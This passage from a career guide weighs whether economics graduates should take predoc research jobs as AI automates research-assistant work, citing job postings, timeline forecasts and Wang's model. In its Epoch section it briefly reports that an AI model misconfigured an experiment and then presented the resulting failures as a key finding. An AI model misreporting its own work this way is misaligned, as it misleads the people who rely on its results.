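The job closest in subject to the old Oxford programme was also in Oxford. In February 2026, the Ellison Institute of Technology, which the technology billionaire Larry Ellison funds, advertised two posts as *Predoctoral Research Fellow*. The fellows would work under Scott on questions such as how AI will affect growth and whether it will lead to abundance.

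In late 2025, shortly before the advertisement appeared, *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reported that the institute had cut its projects from between 10 and 20 to a handful. AI and robotics remained a priority, but the article did not mention economics.

The economics programme survived. In November 2026 the institute published a report by its economists on health, growth and public finances. It is less clear what happened to the predocs on AI. One job site showed the advertisement as new in early June, but job sites often repost old advertisements. The institute also advertised for two postdoctoral fellows on the same AI topics, who would have helped to coordinate the predocs' work, but EconJobMarket marks that search as suspended or cancelled. The institute did fill an earlier predoc post that it advertised until February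 2025. Applicants should ask Scott whether the institute hired anyone in 2026 and how much of their time goes to AI.

### Data work and theory

Most of these jobs would train someone to measure what AI has already done. Babina's team builds measures of AI investment from company data, and Maghzian and Thompson study AI adoption. Even the Ellison Institute, which lists very broad questions about growth and abundance, wanted predocs to build datasets and do empirical analysis. The Global Priorities Institute, by contrast, favoured theory because there was little data on its questions about the distant future.

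This is useful practice for someone who wants to estimate how AI affects wages. It's less useful for someone who wants to model an economy in which AI can do nearly all work, because no such economy exists to collect data from. The institute's argument for theory applies to that kind of modeling. A predoc can still use data work to learn which of a model's assumptions are realistic, but two years is a long time to spend on it.

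A few jobs involve more theory. Matthew Rabin at Harvard is hiring a predoc in behavioural and microeconomic theory, with no stated connection to AI. Columbia University advertised a two-year post with Dmitry Taubinsky, Benjamin Lockwood and Luigi Butera, starting in summer 2026. It covered taxation, retirement savings and AI, and included computational work to test the predictions of economic theory. Theorists who cannot find a job like these may do better with advanced coursework.

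### Choosing between two offers

Suppose a graduate who wants to study AI and wages has two offers, both for two years at $65,000. One is from an assistant professor who measures how firms use AI. This professor has had two predocs, and both entered top-20 PhD programmes. The other offer is from a famous professor who studies pensions and has had 15 predocs. Ten of them applied for PhDs, and six entered top-20 programmes.

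The assistant professor's record looks better, with two out of two against six out of ten. But if each of those two predocs had a 60% chance of success, both would succeed 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so two cases are too few to show that the AI job leads to better placements. The pensions professor's record is more informative, but only because we also know that five people never applied. The graduate should ask both professors for the names of all their former predocs, including any who left early or were rejected, and talk to a few of them.

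The assistant professor should be asked:

- Does a senior co-author work on the project, and would that person know my work well enough to write a letter?
- How much of my first year would go to building the dataset, and when would I start estimating the effects of AI?
- Is there money for the second year, and do you expect to stay at this university?

The pensions professor needs different questions, because a famous person's letter is worth much less if a project manager has to supply its contents:

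- How often would I meet you, and who would check my work each week?
- What did your last predoc do that you could describe in a letter?
- Could I use the pension records for a project of my own, for example on whether people whose jobs AI can do retire earlier?

The AI job is the better choice if a senior co-author would supervise the graduate and write a second letter, because it then offers most of what the pensions job does, on a subject the graduate already wants to study.

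The choice is harder if the assistant professor would write the only letter from the job. Someone aiming for the highest-ranked departments might then prefer the pensions job, as long as the famous professor meets predocs regularly and the work seems interesting enough to do well for two years. PhD students can choose their own dissertation topics, so the graduate could return to AI later. But we have only weak evidence that doing a predoc improves the odds of admission, so a somewhat better-known letter writer is not worth two years of work that the graduate expects to dislike. If former predocs say they rarely saw the famous professor, the AI job is the better choice.

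## Is the delay worth it as AI takes over research assistants' work?

Someone who starts a one- or two-year predoc in summer 2027 and then takes five to seven years over a PhD will finish between 2033 and 2036. If they started the PhD in 2027 instead, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

Forecasters disagree widely about what economists will be doing by then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A predoc who starts in July 2027 would at that point have been in the job for less than six months.

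On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If they are right, economists who study AI should still have plenty of work in the 2030s.

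The shorter forecast relies heavily on one report. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up from AI at less than 4%. The forecast changed this much in one autumn, so it could easily change again before a predoc has to apply for PhDs.

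The cost of the delay depends on how long the work lasts. Suppose that a PhD takes six years, and that from some date onwards AI does everything a newly trained economist could do:

| AI takes over in | Years of work after a PhD started in 2027 | Years of work if a two-year predoc comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 0 |
| 2036 | 3 | 1 |
| 2065 | 32 | 30 |

If AI takes over the work in 2029, neither route leads to a career, and if it does so in 2065, a two-year delay hardly matters. The delay matters most in the middle case, where it uses up two thirds of the career. Someone who is unsure which forecasters to believe has reason to give that case some weight.

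The table counts only work done after the PhD, though predocs and PhD students also contribute to research. It also treats the plan as fixed, but a predoc can decide about the PhD in autumn 2028 and will know much more about AI by then. So short timelines are a stronger argument against committing to a PhD than against taking a paid job for a year or two.

### How AI changes the job

Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, wrote some advice about AI for PhD students. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, considers three cases:

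- AI becomes better than humans at all intellectual tasks, and investing in skills is probably pointless.
- AI becomes excellent at what it already does fairly well, such as coding, writing and proofs, but stays worse than good researchers at other things. If those include taste and choosing problems, these skills become more valuable.
- AI levels off slightly above its level in April 2026. Andrews finds this implausible, but thinks that even then researchers who failed to learn the tools would be at a major disadvantage.

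Andrews tells students not to give the first case much weight, because nothing they learn now would help them if it happened. This makes sense for people who have already decided to finish a PhD. A graduate who hasn't started one could still do something else with those years, so the first case matters more to them. Andrews mentions that some people respond to that possibility by trying to earn as much as they can now.

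The second case would change a predoc's job most. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into producing something, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it is what you wanted. AI has made production much easier, and cleaning data and running regressions are mostly production. Andrews says that AI can already do some of the work a researcher would need an assistant for, but that its mistakes can look plausible and take expertise to detect.

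Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A good predoc should catch that kind of mistake. But Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

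Newer models had similar weaknesses in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

A professor might still prefer a model that falls short of this standard because it is much cheaper and faster than a person. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that if forced to choose between today's AI and 20 staff with current or future PhDs, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. He defends the remark in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) and discusses what it means for people who learn by doing such work.

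AI is taking over much of the work that Northwestern's admissions chairs call mechanical. This could leave predocs more time for work that shows judgement, but it is also a problem for them because people often acquire judgement by doing the mechanical work. Someone who has never matched two datasets by hand may not think to check whether the match lost a third of the firms.

### Are there fewer predoc jobs?

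There does not seem to be a published count of predoc openings for 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from the acknowledgements in economics papers. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) studied all 11,718 working papers that the NBER issued from 2018 to October 2026. Of the papers issued before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 40% thanked a research assistant, compared with 37% of those issued afterwards.

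Part of that small decline may be a return to normal, since 2021 and 2022 had the highest shares. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the drop is only two to two and a half percentage points. However, authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after ChatGPT's release. The sharpest change was in the NBER's series on statistical methods, where authors thanked an assistant in only 2 of 28 papers in 2026, compared with 29% to 52% of papers in earlier years. But 28 papers is a small sample, and the same authors still thanked assistants in 39% of their other papers that year.

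Acknowledgements also lag behind hiring. A paper from 2026 may thank someone who started work in 2023, and AI tools that could carry out a long empirical task with little supervision arrived only in 2025. Wallsten's method may be a better guide to what comes next. Claude read and classified the acknowledgements under Wallsten's direction, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication, work that a professor would probably have given to research assistants a few years ago.

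In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll data to show that, between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and they do not claim that AI caused all of it. Professors who hire research assistants with grant money may also behave differently from firms.

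Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, is less worried about partial automation. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi for the group's podcast, Todd pointed out that radiologist employment has risen even though AI is good at reading scans. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans, so AI makes them somewhat more productive and hospitals still want them.

Predocs look more exposed to AI because data work takes up most of their time. The number of jobs could still stay steady if professors use the time they save to start more projects, and Andrews expects AI to make some new projects feasible.

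### Wang's model of predocs and AI

In the absence of good data, Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, offers a theory of how AI might change the whole arrangement. It starts with the familiar bargain of lower pay in exchange for a professor's letter. In simplified notation, a predoc's payoff is:

payoff = *w* − *c* + *β* × *P* × *V*

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the effort, *P* is the chance of admission to a top PhD programme and *V* is the value of getting in. *β* is a number below one that discounts this value because it comes later. Nobody can enforce the promise of an honest letter, so the bargain depends on the professor's reputation.

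Next, the professor decides how many predocs to hire. AI can substitute for predocs by taking over routine tasks. It can also complement them by making them more productive at the creative tasks that remain. In Wang's model, professors hire fewer predocs if the substitution effect is strong enough and more if the complementary effect is.

Wang expects professors to respond differently to AI. Those who want as many papers as possible will tend to automate, and their remaining predocs will mostly manage AI's work. Those who want a few outstanding papers will look for one excellent predoc to help with ideas. Wang associates the first type with business schools and the second with top economics departments. If so, business schools should be cutting back on predocs more than economics departments are. Wallsten found that authors thanked assistants less than before, but found no difference in the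 decline between business-school authors and others. This is only weak evidence against Wang, because acknowledgments are a poor measure of hiring.

The last stage is admission, which Wang treats as a contest for a fixed number of places. Suppose 200 people have strong applications for 100 places and committees cannot tell them apart, so each has a 50% chance. AI then helps another 100 people produce equally strong applications, and each person's chance falls to 33%. The newcomers get about 33 places, all of which would have gone to the original 200. Refusing to use AI would not protect any of those 200, because their applications would then look weaker than everyone else's. If universities also cut the number of places to 80, each person's chance falls to 27%.

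AI also makes good work less informative. Suppose the rewards for excellent work on a project are worth 30 extra hours of effort to a predoc. If excellent work takes a strong predoc 20 extra hours and a weak one 40, only the strong one will do it, so the professor can treat it as a sign of ability. If AI cuts those times to 15 and 25 hours and the rewards stay the same, both predocs will produce excellent work, and the professor can no longer tell them apart by looking at it.

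The problem is worse if a predoc can get good results with little effort, which Wang calls "effort laundering". A tidy dataset and a polished literature review used to show that someone had worked carefully for weeks, but now they may show only that someone gave a model good instructions. Wang therefore expects professors to pay more attention to how predocs work and to contributions that AI could not have made. Professors might ask a predoc to explain in person why they dropped certain observations, or what result would change their mind.

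All of this is theory without data. Wang assumes that AI makes the work easier for weaker predocs especially, and doesn't measure how many professors are automating or whether committees trust letters less. The model also allows only good and bad letters, but in practice, letters that compare a predoc with earlier ones would still help a committee choose among 300 strong applicants. The paper contains a stray reference to "the user's query", which suggests that a chatbot drafted some of it.

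### What else could a graduate do?

Todd thinks people can move into work on AI's risks within months, and names economists among the specialists the field needs. He suggests doing some reading and a short course, asking organisations what they need, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. Someone who does this in 2027 could be working on AI policy while a predoc is still learning a professor's code, which matters a great deal if Lifland and colleagues are right.

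But Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, partly because a new graduate can do much less right now than a senior official. Many of the openings Todd describes are in operations and communications. These jobs may be very useful, but they won't teach someone to do economic research.

Independent papers come closer to that. The Effective Altruism Forum guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* lists questions that a graduate could start on without a job. One, from contract theory, is what arrangement would be best if a worker could severely harm the employer, as an AI system might. A known result shows that contracts paying a fixed share of output are best when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, but it assumes that the worker can't cause such harm. A student with strong theory training could work on this without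 a dataset.

The guide advises people to ask AI policy and safety researchers what they need before choosing a question, and to find a mentor. It also warns that microeconomic work on existential catastrophe may be hard to publish. Fellowships are another option, but they typically recommend that applicants have a graduate degree.

Short courses take much less time than a predoc. BlueDot Impact offers one with five self-paced units of about an hour and a half each, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Economics of Transformative AI (Multi week course)*. A research assistant could finish it in a week of evenings while keeping the job.

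In a good predoc, an experienced economist watches a research assistant work for a year or two, corrects their mistakes and can then describe their judgement to admissions committees. This is hard to get from any of these alternatives, and it is more valuable if Wang is right about polished work. A committee may wonder how much of an impressive independent paper was written by AI, and a supervisor who discussed the project every week can tell them. Many research assistants also get to use detailed data on firms or workers that an independent researcher could not easily obtain.

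That can justify the delay for someone who wants a research career but has no recommendation letter from an experienced economist who knows their work well. The delay is harder to justify for someone who already has such a letter and a PhD offer they would happily accept. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all economists' work by 2030 should probably look for direct work first, though a predoc on AI could be a reasonable second choice because it pays a salary and doesn't commit them to a PhD.

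The advantage disappears if the supervising economist only sends instructions and collects the results, because AI can increasingly carry out such instructions. Applicants should ask how much of the last predoc's work AI could have done.
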